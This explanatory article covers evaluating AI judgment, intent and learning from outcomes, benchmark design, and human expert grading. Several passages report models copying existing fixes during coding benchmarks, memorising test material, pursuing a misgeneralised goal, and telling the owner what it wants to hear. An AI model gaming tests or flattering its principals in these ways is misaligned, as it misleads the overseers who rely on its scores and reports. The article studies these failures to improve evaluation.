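# Evaluating open-ended judgment, goal-directed intent and learning from outcomes in AI systems

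## What judgment, intent and learning from outcomes mean in a test

Evaluations measure what AI systems can do and how they behave, mostly by asking questions and using a program to compare the answers with the correct ones. Judgment, intent and learning from outcomes are hard to test this way. Judgment is choosing or assessing well when competent people can disagree and there is no answer key. Intent is the result a system acted to bring about, as distinct from side effects, errors and misunderstandings. Learning from outcomes is a lasting change in what a system does, caused by the results of its earlier actions.

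### Basic terms

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on large amounts of text so that it can write, translate or summarise. The network contains a very large number of adjustable values, called weights or parameters. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights based on examples, and they normally stay fixed once people start using the model.

Reinforcement learning is one way of training a model, in which the developer rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. This adjusts the model's weights so that it becomes more likely to produce whatever was rewarded.

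The context window is the text that a model can take into account at once. It holds the standing instructions, any examples, and the record of what the system has done so far in the session. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a model's fastest and most volatile store of information. Even a window of a million tokens (word fragments) is finite, and models use very long contexts unevenly.

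The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, defines an agent as a system that carries out complex tasks adaptively, uses tools and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. Most current agents consist of a language model and ordinary software, often called a harness, that passes information to the model and executes its actions.

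A benchmark is a standardised test on a fixed set of tasks. Every benchmark needs a reference standard to compare responses with, such as an answer key, a panel of experts or a later event. A task is verifiable if a fixed procedure can mark the result right or wrong, as when software tests check a piece of code.

One invented example will illustrate all three capacities. A small shop sells groceries, coffee beans and umbrellas. Its owner gives a language-model agent access to the till records, stock list and supplier invoices, and asks it to set prices every morning so that the shop does well. AI agents have also run real shops.

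### Judgment

Rain is on the way, and the agent is deciding what to charge for umbrellas that cost the shop £5 each and normally sell for £8. It expects to sell 30 at £8, for a profit of £90, or 24 at £12, for a profit of £168. The day's sales will show how accurate the forecast was for the price it chose, but not whether an extra £78 is worth irritating 24 customers, some of whom come in every day. Two experienced shopkeepers could look at the same figures and disagree about that.

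Economists have a narrower definition of judgment that isolates this last part. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, start from the textbook account of a decision under uncertainty. A decision-maker picks the action $x$ that makes the expected payoff as large as possible:

$$\max_{x} \int u(x,\theta)\, dF(\theta \mid s)$$

Here $\theta$ is the state of the world (how many people want umbrellas), $s$ is a signal about it (the weather forecast), and $F(\theta \mid s)$ is the probability of each state given the signal. Prediction supplies $F$. The function $u$ is the value of each action in each state, which textbooks usually assume is known. Agrawal and colleagues drop that assumption and call the effortful process of working out $u$ "judgment".

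Their example is a bank that must approve or refuse a card payment. If the bank knew whether the payment was fraudulent, the decision would be easy. When it is unsure, it also needs to know how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose that approving a fraud costs £100 and refusing an honest customer costs £5 in lost goodwill. The bank should then refuse the payment if the chance of fraud is above 5/105, or just under 5%. If offending an honest customer costs £50 instead, the threshold rises to 50/150, or a third. Given the same prediction of a 10% chance of fraud, the bank should refuse the payment in the first case and approve it in the second.

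This distinction keeps a test from counting good forecasting as good judgment. But a test can't use the 2018 definition unchanged, because it assumed that only humans could determine payoffs, which rules out machine judgment before any testing. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb have since loosened that assumption. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025) allows that generative AI supplies some judgment, and it divides judgment into two kinds. Payoff judgment is knowing which action to take in a given state. Opportunity judgment is noticing that something could be improved, such as seeing that the shop could lend umbrellas against a deposit. The broader definition used in testing covers both, along with assessments that lead to no action, such as whether an essay is good.

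An answer key can be missing for different reasons, and the reason determines what a tester can do about it.

Sometimes a tester can't check an answer until later. A forecast made on Friday of how many umbrellas a shop will sell on Saturday, for example, can be checked on Sunday. The tester must also allow for luck, which can make a sound forecast wrong or a careless one right. Even after the wait, some results remain unknown. If the shop charged £12 for an umbrella, its sales records don't show what would have happened at £8 that same day.

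Some questions have a correct answer that takes a lot of work to establish. An accountant could determine whether a supplier has overcharged the shop over three years, but it might take two weeks. Huyen, in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, gives the example of a book summary. Anyone can reject gibberish, but a grader may have to read the book to check a coherent summary. Similarly, few people can tell whether a doctoral-level mathematical proof is wrong. In such cases, testers often rely on experts' recorded verdicts, which can themselves be mistaken.

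Sometimes no single answer exists. Huyen points out that an open-ended task has so many acceptable responses that nobody could list them all. It is harder when people disagree about what makes a response good, as with the umbrella price. More data would narrow the dispute over how customers react, but it would not settle how much the owner should care about them. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, place judgment in such cases, where nobody can write the objective down as code. "So that the shop does well" is an objective like that.

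A single price can involve judgment, intent and learning from outcomes all at once, so a tester has to say which part of the decision is under test. Some of the agent's behavior in the shop can also look like judgment when it isn't. The agent may write a persuasive memo for a poor price. It may apply a fixed 60% markup to everything, which gives sensible prices on most days without weighing anything. It may also guess what the owner wants to hear.

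### Intent

In March the agent cuts the price of coffee beans from £6 a bag to £3, although each bag cost the shop £4. The café next door, which also sells beans, loses customers. What was the agent trying to do?

Two questions related to this one are easier to answer. The first is what the agent can do, such as work out a margin or foresee the effect on the café. The second is what it tends to do, such as discount readily across many products and weeks. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) calls the first a capability and the second a propensity, and shows why they need to be measured separately. More of a capability is always better, but too much or too little of a propensity can do harm. For example, an agent ends up with stale coffee if it never discounts and goes broke if it always does. The chance of success is therefore high within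 some band of the propensity and lower on both sides.

The width of the band depends on the task. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues imagine a system with a liking for red that must choose the pot with more money in it. If the red pot holds $100, a slight liking is enough to make it choose wrongly when the blue pot holds $101, but only a strong liking will when the blue pot holds $200. Similarly, an agent that leans towards a familiar supplier will look unbiased as long as the price gaps are large. The researchers also warn that tests often confuse tendency with ability when situations differ in difficulty. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the EU's code of practice for AI requires developers to examine propensities, such as a tendency to make things up, as well as capabilities.

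Neither a capability nor a propensity settles why the agent cut the price of coffee. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, offer a test in plain words. An agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing that some other action would also bring it about would make that other action just as good for the agent. Their example is Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If the money were coming anyway, Bob would leave the garage alone, so he intended to collect it. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still light the fire. He knew about the car, but its destruction was a side effect. (Lawyers sometimes count near-certain side effects as "indirect" intent. The definition of Ward and colleagues leaves them out.)

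To apply the test to the coffee example, we run the agent again on the same records with one fact changed. Suppose a wholesaler has promised to buy every unsold bag at full price. If the agent now leaves the price at £6, it had been trying to clear the stock. Suppose instead that the café has already closed for good. If the agent still cuts the price, it was not doing so to hurt the café.

An agent can have several reasons for one action. It may have cut the price both to clear the stock and to bring people through the door, in which case it may keep the discount if only one result is guaranteed and drop it only if both are. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes whose guarantee would change the agent's action. Steps towards a goal also count as intended, so an agent that changes the price labels in order to sell the coffee intended to change the labels. The test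 also depends on the agent's beliefs, so a tester learns nothing from using a wholesaler's promise that the agent does not believe.

Beliefs also distinguish intent from error and misunderstanding. If the agent misread the invoice and thought the coffee cost £1 a bag, it did not intend to sell at a loss. If the owner wrote "move the coffee", meaning to another shelf, and the agent thought this meant selling it off quickly, it intended to sell the coffee but not to disobey.

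An agent's training history is an unreliable guide to its goal. Suppose a developer trained the agent by reinforcement learning in a simulated shop, with profit as the reward, and high profits always came with high sales in the simulation. The agent could have learned to pursue sales instead of profit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this kind of failure goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training data and wrongly applies it in new situations.

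The definition concerns how the agent's choices would change, so it doesn't require a view on whether the agent has an inner life. A related notion, goal-directedness, is how fully a system uses its abilities to bring about a given result, and researchers have formal measures for it. An agent that can compare invoices and has been told to protect the margin, but never opens the invoices, is not very goal-directed.

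### Learning from outcomes

The agent charged £12 for an umbrella on the rainy Saturday, and several regulars stayed away over the next week. If the agent learns from outcomes, that result will change how it prices umbrellas the next time it rains. The change can occur in four places.

The lesson can sit in the context window. The agent sets a lower price while Saturday's figures and the complaints are still there. Researchers call this in-context learning. The weights have not changed, so the lesson is lost when the session ends or the window fills up. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) sets a stricter standard for continual learning in agents, requiring feedback to update either the model's parameters or some persistent state in the harness.

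Stored notes meet that bar, as when an agent writes "regulars resent rain pricing" in a file and reads the file again in April. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes coding agents that work this way, revising written skills after feedback while the underlying model stays frozen. Notes are easy to write and easy for people to inspect, but the agent has to retrieve the right one at the right time. It can also misapply a lesson from one kind of task to another, as when a note about umbrellas in the rain leads it to hold down the price of ice cream in July.

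A person or an automatic process can also change the model's weights by training it further on the shop's own history. In the comparison by Hou and colleagues, the weights take the most resources to update and give the most stable recall.

Finally, the developer can make the change, as when the owner adds "never raise prices in bad weather" to the instructions or the AI company releases a new version of the model. The shop's prices show a lasting improvement, but the agent has learned nothing from what happened on Saturday. Hou and colleagues' survey of how whole systems evolve includes successive model versions and rule files that developers revise. That is reasonable for a survey, but such changes would distort the results of a test of what the agent itself learned.

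Learning also differs from extra effort because it lasts. A system that searches longer or samples several answers before choosing may answer one question better, but, as Hou and colleagues note, the system is usually unchanged afterwards. Memory alone does not count as learning from outcomes either. An agent that saves a supplier's new price list has stored something useful, but that information did not come from the results of its own actions.

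Higher sales alone don't show that the agent running the shop has learned, because December sales will exceed November's either way. Huyen makes the same point about product recommendation systems. Purchases can rise because of a promotion or a product launch, so the developer needs to compare customers who see the recommendations with customers who don't. For learning, the natural comparison is with the stateless baseline, which is the same system on the same tasks with all memory of earlier ones removed. The gain is the system's performance with accumulated experience minus its performance at that baseline.

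### What every test has to state

A claim that a system has one of these capacities means little until the tester states what the test compares the system with, which rival explanation it rules out, and what result would count against the claim. For the shop, the answers might look like this.

| Capacity | Comparison | Rival explanation to exclude | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
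| Judgment about prices | A fixed markup, and prices set by experienced shopkeepers | Graders were swayed by the agent's explanations | Shopkeepers who see only the prices like the fixed markup at least as much |
| Intent to clear the coffee | The same agent and records, with the sale of the stock guaranteed | The agent misread the cost, or discounts everything | The agent makes the same cut although no stock is left to clear |
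| Learning from past prices | The stateless baseline over the same weeks | The season, a new model version, or longer computation | Prices are just as good with the notes deleted |

How much a positive result shows depends on what the agent is compared with. An agent that beats a fixed markup but loses to every shopkeeper in town has shown some judgment, though perhaps not enough to run the shop. The last column is best filled in before the test begins, because almost any pattern of prices can be given a flattering explanation afterwards. It also needs enough data to support it. For example, finding no gain over three rainy days is not enough to show that the agent has learned nothing about umbrellas.

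## Why most benchmarks use answers that can be checked

Most AI benchmarks use tasks with checkable answers, because they are cheap to mark and their scores are easy to reproduce and compare. Developers can also use the same checks to train models. But a program can check only part of what people want from a piece of work, and someone still has to decide what it should check.

### How common checkable answers are

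Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. They started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and searched the titles and abstracts for such benchmarks, which left 2,189 papers. A language model screened out the clearly irrelevant ones, and 29 experts read the rest and answered a fixed set of questions about each benchmark.

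The most common scoring method was exact matching, which counts a response as right only if it is the same as the stored answer.

| Scoring method | Benchmarks using it at least partly | Benchmarks using nothing else |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 81.3% | 40.7% |
| Partial credit against a correct answer | 20.9% | 0.9% |
| Model grader | 17.1% | 3.1% |
| Human ratings | 13.0% | 1.8% |

Benchmarks also use exact matching for subjects without clear-cut answers. Among the benchmarks that defined what they were measuring, 47.8% used a contested definition, such as one of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of all benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity, meaning that the score reflects the ability or trait the benchmark claims to measure.

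The sample behind these figures ends in 2024, so model graders may be more common now, and it leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. The reviewers' answers also involved judgment. When two of them read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Why designers prefer them

The most obvious reason is the time that marking takes. If a benchmark has 1,000 questions and a person needs ten minutes to mark each answer, marking takes 167 hours for each model. A program can do it in minutes. In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, Jason Wei draws on his experience building benchmarks at Google and recommends at least 1,000 examples, because scores on smaller sets fluctuate too much. He also thinks a benchmark needs a single headline number and must be easy to run. He liked BIG-Bench,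 a large collection of tasks, but it never caught on, and he blames the effort of running it.

Checkable answers also make results easier to reproduce. Two people who run the same grading program on the same answers get the same score, and a developer who doubts a mark can check why the program gave it. Wei notes that researchers quickly abandon a benchmark if they disagree with its grading.

Scores can still depend on details of the set-up. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, complain that different benchmarks use their own scoring rules and scripts, which makes results hard to reproduce and compare. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, met this problem when they tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked some of their model rankings against those of an earlier project, HELM. On ten benchmarks the rankings agreed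 well, with an average correlation of 0.74. On four others, where the models wrote free text and a program looked for an exact label, the correlation was only 0.25, probably because HELM's prompts included worked examples and theirs did not. Only three models appeared in both projects, so the exact correlations mean little, but a model can clearly lose marks for giving a correct answer in the wrong form.

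Finally, a common scale lets people compare many systems at once, as on a leaderboard. Convenience also affects which benchmarks researchers study. Desai and colleagues left out every benchmark that needed human marking so they could automate the scoring.

### How the same checks train models

Developers can turn a check into a reward for reinforcement learning. People call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

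The developer first collects problems with known answers, such as competition maths questions or programming tasks with software tests. The model then attempts a problem several times. Its attempts differ because it picks its words partly at random. A program checks each result and gives it a reward $r$ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights $w$ to increase the average reward over all the problems:

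$$\max_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_w(\cdot \mid q)}\big[\,r(q,a)\,\big]$$

Here $q$ is a problem, $a$ is an attempt, and $\pi_w(a \mid q)$ is the probability that the model with weights $w$ makes that attempt. In one common version, the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average reward for the same problem. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25. The two right attempts score 0.75 above it and become more likely, while the six wrong ones score 0.25 below it and become less likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem.

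Reinforcement learning doesn't require anyone to show the model how to solve a problem, but it needs far more attempts than people could mark by hand. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* reports that the first version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on each problem from a well-known maths competition, and the May 2025 version used about 23,000. With a right-or-wrong reward, an attempt of that length receives a single mark.

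Karpathy, an AI researcher, describes this kind of training as practice and gives three conditions for it: the system must be able to start again, make many attempts and have the result rewarded (quoted in Willison, 2025). A simulated shop can meet all three, but the owner of a real shop can't rerun a rainy Saturday with the same customers.

Wei turned this idea into a general claim. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, starts from the fact that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but very little time to check. Other tasks go the opposite way. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to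 verify. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at once.
- The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions by how good they are, as well as pass or fail them.

Setting a price for umbrellas meets these criteria poorly, because competent shopkeepers disagree about the right price and the owner may need a week to notice that regular customers are staying away.

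The law helps explain why developers put effort into checkable tasks. A good check gives them both a benchmark and a way to train systems to score higher on it. The potential for training also gives them a reason to make tasks more checkable, for example by writing an answer key or a thorough set of software tests in advance. Wing VC's *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify* reports that in 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal.

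"Law" is too strong a word for the evidence, and another version of Wei's essay calls it a "rule". He doesn't measure how verifiable tasks are or how easily models learn them, so his claim that the two are proportional is a guess. His main evidence is that most proposed benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved them. He also says that benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. If so, the well-known benchmarks that AI has solved would mostly be checkable even if models were improving just as quickly on tasks that can't be checked. Testing the law would require comparing progress on checkable and uncheckable tasks of similar difficulty.

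### What a passing test can miss

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, has compared automatic tests with human review of the same code, written for open-source software projects. Contributors to these projects propose changes, called patches or pull requests, and maintainers decide whether to merge them into the official code.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large projects. The maintainers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task. The agent worked without seeing the original human authors' tests and passed them 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR's staff then read one patch for each of 15 tasks and judged that none was ready to merge.

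Eleven of those 15 had failed the tests, so the comparison depends on the four that passed. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one did not do its main job correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a patch that had passed. That is about a third of the time the original task took, so the agent's work would still have been useful.

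Four patches are too few to give a reliable percentage, and METR's staff would not be the ones deciding whether to merge them. METR (2026) fixed both problems in a larger study. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source projects. A system succeeds on an issue if its patch passes the project's tests. Four active maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 issues. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

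The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had already accepted, and said they would merge only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by this 68% baseline, so a model with a merge rate of 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models still scored an average of 24 percentage points lower under human review than on the automatic tests. METR concluded that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

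The baseline comes from only 47 patches, so the true figure could plausibly be as low as 55%. Based on METR's averages, that would reduce the gap to about 16 points, so chance error in the baseline can't explain all of it.

Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's standards, some for breaking other parts of the software, and some for not fixing the original problem. METR had told them not to require that patches include new tests, which ruled out one possible reason for rejection.

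The gap does not show that the models could not write acceptable code, because each had only one attempt, whereas a human developer normally gets comments and revises. METR thinks that better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. METR also found signs that scores under human review were rising more slowly than test scores, but this difference largely disappeared when METR included only models that were the best available at their release.

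A check can also be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. BBQ is a benchmark for social bias. One of its questions says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that models' rankings by accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with their rankings on other bias benchmarks.

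### The judgment behind a checkable score

Someone has to decide which questions to include, what the check should require, and what counts as a fair pass. The history of SWE-bench shows how much these decisions matter.

SWE-bench Verified was an attempt to fix an earlier benchmark, SWE-bench. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented it as a subset that people had validated. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) advised developers to stop relying on it. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve. According to the blog Useful Machines, 59.4% of them had material faults in the tests or the problem description, and some tests rejected working code.

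OpenAI chose problems that o3 found hard, so the share of faulty problems in the whole benchmark is probably lower than 59.4%. But 59.4% of 138 is about 82 problems, which is already 16% of the full 500. METR found far fewer wrongly rejected patches. Its maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 issues and found valid work in only one case. The two results are compatible because METR did not single out hard problems, and it counted actual patches that the tests had wrongly failed, while OpenAI looked for faults that could affect any solution.

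OpenAI's other complaint was contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could all reproduce some of the original fixes from memory. It adds that OpenAI may have had a strategic interest in retiring the benchmark, since contamination can inflate rivals' scores.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that too. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the faulty tasks were too strict, too vague or misleading, and that OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. By then, according to OpenAI, the best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of those tasks were broken, the leading model must have passed some of the broken ones, because only 70% were sound. It might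 have guessed an unstated requirement, remembered the original code, or met a test that was too easy to satisfy, but the score alone doesn't show which.

Testers also have to decide how to handle cheating. In METR's 2025 study, the agent sometimes found the original human solution online, and METR excluded those runs. The company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied existing solutions.

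Suppose a system passes 60 of 100 tasks but copies the answer in 20 of those 60. Its score is 60% if copying counts as success, 40% if it counts as failure, and 50% if the tester drops those 20 tasks. Running the tests doesn't determine which score is right. That depends on what the score is for and what the instructions allowed. A company that wants working code may not mind if an agent finds an existing fix, but a researcher who wants to know whether the agent can write one should not count it.

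### Why checkable tests are still useful

Checkable tests still have value despite these faults. OpenAI says SWE-bench Verified gave a strong signal of progress in the period after its release. METR's human reviewers saw improvement too. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, for example, many patches went from failing the tests to having only code-quality problems. METR says that benchmarks contain useful information and that people can use them to compare models, but it objects to reading a score of 60% as meaning that a model can resolve 60% of real issues.

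A clear check also makes failure hard to hide, because an outsider can rerun a test that a patch failed. When a reviewer says that an essay shows good judgment, an outsider may be unable to tell whether the reviewer liked the argument or the style. Wei raises this concern about pairwise comparisons, where it is unclear how much style counts relative to correctness. Human verdicts are also noisy. The maintainers, for example, rejected about a third of the patches that their own projects had accepted.

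Model graders may introduce distortions of their own. When Desai and colleagues compared how benchmarks rank models, they found that sharing a format, such as multiple choice or free text marked by a model grader, predicted similar rankings better than measuring the same concept did. The effect was strongest for benchmarks that used model graders. Replacing the answer key therefore doesn't remove the effects of the scoring method, although the graders weren't necessarily wrong, since writing a free response may call on different abilities from choosing an option.

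### Checking claims of error

Some answers are too long or difficult for people to mark as a whole. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose that people instead judge narrow claims that an answer contains an error. A mathematician might not be able to verify a 50-page proof but could still see that one step doesn't follow from the one before.

One model writes a question and answers it. A second model can challenge that answer or argue that the question is badly posed, and if either objection succeeds, the question is thrown out. Otherwise the second model answers the question, and the first must accept that answer or point to a specific error. The two can debate the alleged error, and then other models vote on it. If the vote is not unanimous, a person decides. An answer counts as correct if nobody establishes an error in it.

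The method also estimates how hard each question is from the results:

$$\Pr(\text{the answer survives}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta-\alpha-\delta)}}$$

In this formula, $\beta$ is the strength of the answering model, $\alpha$ is the strength of the model that wrote the question, and $\delta$ is how much harder the question is than the questions that model usually writes. If $\beta = \alpha + \delta$, the answer has a 50% chance of surviving.

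Marro and colleagues tried this with eight models and 44 areas of mathematics, which gave 352 questions and 2,464 answers. The human decisions took about 90 hours. The resulting scores correlated with results from three maths competitions at 0.82 to 0.85. They also predicted the outcome of 92% of new question-and-answer pairs, compared with 65% for a simple baseline. Replacing the human judges with models, even one as weak as GPT-3.5, barely changed the rankings.

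This is encouraging, but the models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, and almost any sensible test would rank those two correctly. It would be harder to rank models of similar strength. An answer may also survive only because the critics were too weak to find its mistakes.

The method works best where people can demonstrate errors, and Marro and colleagues warn against applying it to subjects such as ethics or creative writing. It could still help with part of a judgment. If the shop's agent misread the cost of an umbrella, a critic could point to the invoice and a person could confirm the mistake in seconds. The invoice would not settle whether £12 is too much to charge a regular customer in the rain.

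### Deciding whether to make a task checkable

A tester who wants an automatic score for how well the agent sets prices could use the following steps to find out how much of the task a program can score accurately.

1. **Describe a good result before designing the check.** For the shop, this might include a healthy profit, little waste, and regular customers who keep coming back.
2. **Ask several competent people to mark the same sample of work separately.** Let them compare facts and mark it again. If they still disagree, an answer key would only record the opinion of whoever wrote it. That part of the task needs another method, such as a panel of experts or a rubric.
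3. **Write a check for the parts they agree on, and try to break it.** Run it on good work that takes an unusual approach and on bad work designed to pass. A rule that every price must exceed cost would wrongly fail a sensible clearance sale and pass an umbrella at £100.
4. **Decide in advance how to treat copied answers and broken tasks.** If the choice changes the result much, publish the score both ways.
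5. **Have people review a sample of the passes and failures.** Mix in human work and hide who produced what. If reviewers reject many more of the system's passes than of the human work, the check is missing something important. Repeat this when new systems arrive, because they may have seen the answers or found new ways to pass.
6. **Name the score after what the program checked.** "Kept the price labels accurate and avoided selling below cost without a reason" is a fair description of a narrow test. "Sets prices well" is not, because the program never looked at whether the regulars came back.

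## Grading judgment with human experts

When no program can grade a piece of work, testers usually ask people who do that kind of work for a living to grade it, and treat their verdicts as the reference standard. The results depend on which tasks the testers pick, who the experts are, what they can see and what form their verdicts take. Experts also disagree and make mistakes, so testers have to measure how good their verdicts are.

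### Choosing tasks and experts

Tasks chosen for convenience may not be typical of a job. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, instead used economic statistics to choose which occupations to test. It took the nine sectors that each make up more than 5% of US GDP and, within each sector, the mainly computer-based occupations with the highest total wages, 44 in all. Professionals from these occupations wrote 1,320 tasks drawn from their own work and supplied a finished product for each. They had 14 years of experience on average, and fewer than 10% of applicants were selected. At least three people reviewed each task, which takes an expert about seven hours to complete.

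GDPval leaves out work that depends on talking to other people, on proprietary software or on extensive unwritten knowledge. Its instructions are also very complete. In a side experiment, GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their original length on average, removing details such as where to find data in the files. Working out what a task requires is part of professional judgment, so results on fully specified tasks probably overstate how well a system would do the whole job.

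Graders should not know who produced the work, because their opinion of AI could affect their verdict. This is hard to achieve because style can reveal the source. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but did not change the style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. A tester can check the blinding by asking graders to guess which work came from an AI and seeing whether they do better than chance.

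For the shop, a tester could draw 60 mornings at random from a year of records and recruit graders who run similar shops in other towns. The graders would see the agent's prices and a shopkeeper's prices in the same layout, without the agent's explanations, so that a persuasive memo could not raise the grade of a poor price.

### Pairwise comparison

In a pairwise comparison, the grader sees two responses to the same task and says which is better, or calls a tie. The method suits work whose quality people can recognise more easily than they can define, such as a slide presentation or a shop window. It ranks the two responses but doesn't measure how good either one is, so the better one may still be bad.

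With many systems to rank, a tester can avoid comparing every pair by using the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each system $i$ a strength $\beta_i$ and assumes that the chance of one system beating another depends only on the gap between their strengths:

$$\Pr(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_i-\beta_j)}}$$

Equal strengths give each side a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 0.4 gives the stronger side a chance of $1/(1+e^{-0.4})$, or about 60%. The gap is measured in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of winning. For example, 60 wins to 40 losses gives odds of 1.5, and the logarithm of 1.5 is about 0.4.

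To fit the model, the tester counts how often each system beat each other one, $w_{ij}$, and finds the strengths that make those results most probable:

$$\max_{\beta}\; \sum_{i \neq j} w_{ij}\,\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_i-\beta_j)}}$$

Only the gaps matter, so the tester sets one system's strength to zero and measures the rest from there.

Suppose shopkeepers prefer agent A's prices to agent B's 60% of the time, and B's to agent C's 60% of the time. The gap between A and C is about 0.8, so the model predicts that A would beat C 69% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. Some of those comparisons are still worth running. If shopkeepers turn out to prefer C to A, they are weighing different things in different pairs, and no single scale of strength can describe their preferences.

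Patwardhan and colleagues compared each AI system directly with a human expert instead of using this model, and reported how often the system won or tied. On a published subset of 220 tasks, each of seven systems attempted every task three times. Three graders compared each attempt with the expert's work, for a total of 1,980 verdicts per system. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with graders rating its work as good as or better than the human's in 47.6% of comparisons. The nine verdicts on each task are correlated, so the margin of error is between 2 and 7 percentage points, depending on the strength of the correlation. The results date from October 2025, and newer models have since replaced all seven tested.

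A win rate also counts a narrow loss the same as a catastrophic one. When other experts reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they most often rated its work "acceptable but subpar". They rated about 29% of it as bad or catastrophic, including about 3% as catastrophic, which meant errors like a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. A company deciding whether to use the system would care more about those 3% than about the narrow losses.

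Graders may also reward polish. Claude Opus 4.1 came out ahead of GPT-5 overall, although its particular strength was appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5's was accuracy. Telling GPT-5 to check its work thoroughly, mostly for formatting faults, raised its win rate by 5 points. Good presentation is part of most professional work, so this doesn't prove the graders were wrong. But a tester who wants to measure judgment should ask for separate verdicts on content and presentation, or put both responses into the same plain format first.

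### Rubrics

A rubric turns an open task into a list of conditions that a grader can check one at a time. It suits long responses when experts can say in advance what a good one must contain, even if they disagree about what it should conclude. Suppose the shop's agent writes a memo recommending a price for umbrellas, and experts draw up the following rubric.

| Criterion | Weight | Does the memo do this? | Points earned |
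|---|---|---|---|
| Considers how regular customers will react | +3 | Yes | 3 |
| Compares the expected profit at both prices | +2 | Yes | 2 |
| Recommends a definite price | +2 | Yes | 2 |
| Says how uncertain the weather forecast is | +1 | No | 0 |
| Invents a fact that is not in the records | −3 | Yes | 0 |

A memo earns the points for a negative criterion if it avoids the fault. This memo earns 7 of the 11 available points, or 64%. Without the invented fact, it would have earned 10, or 91%. A memo recommending £8 and one recommending £12 could both get full marks.

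*MoReBench* (2025) uses this method to test moral reasoning. It contains 1,000 dilemmas. In one, an AI research agent could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules. The researchers recruited 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy. For each dilemma, an expert wrote at least 20 criteria, each covering a single point, and gave each a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A second expert then reviewed the list and could change it. The score runs from 0 for the worst possible response to 100 for an ideal one, which amounts to

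$$s = 100 \times \frac{\sum_j |p_j|\, z_j}{\sum_j |p_j|}$$

where $p_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $z_j$ is 1 if the response meets a positive criterion or avoids a negative one, and 0 otherwise.

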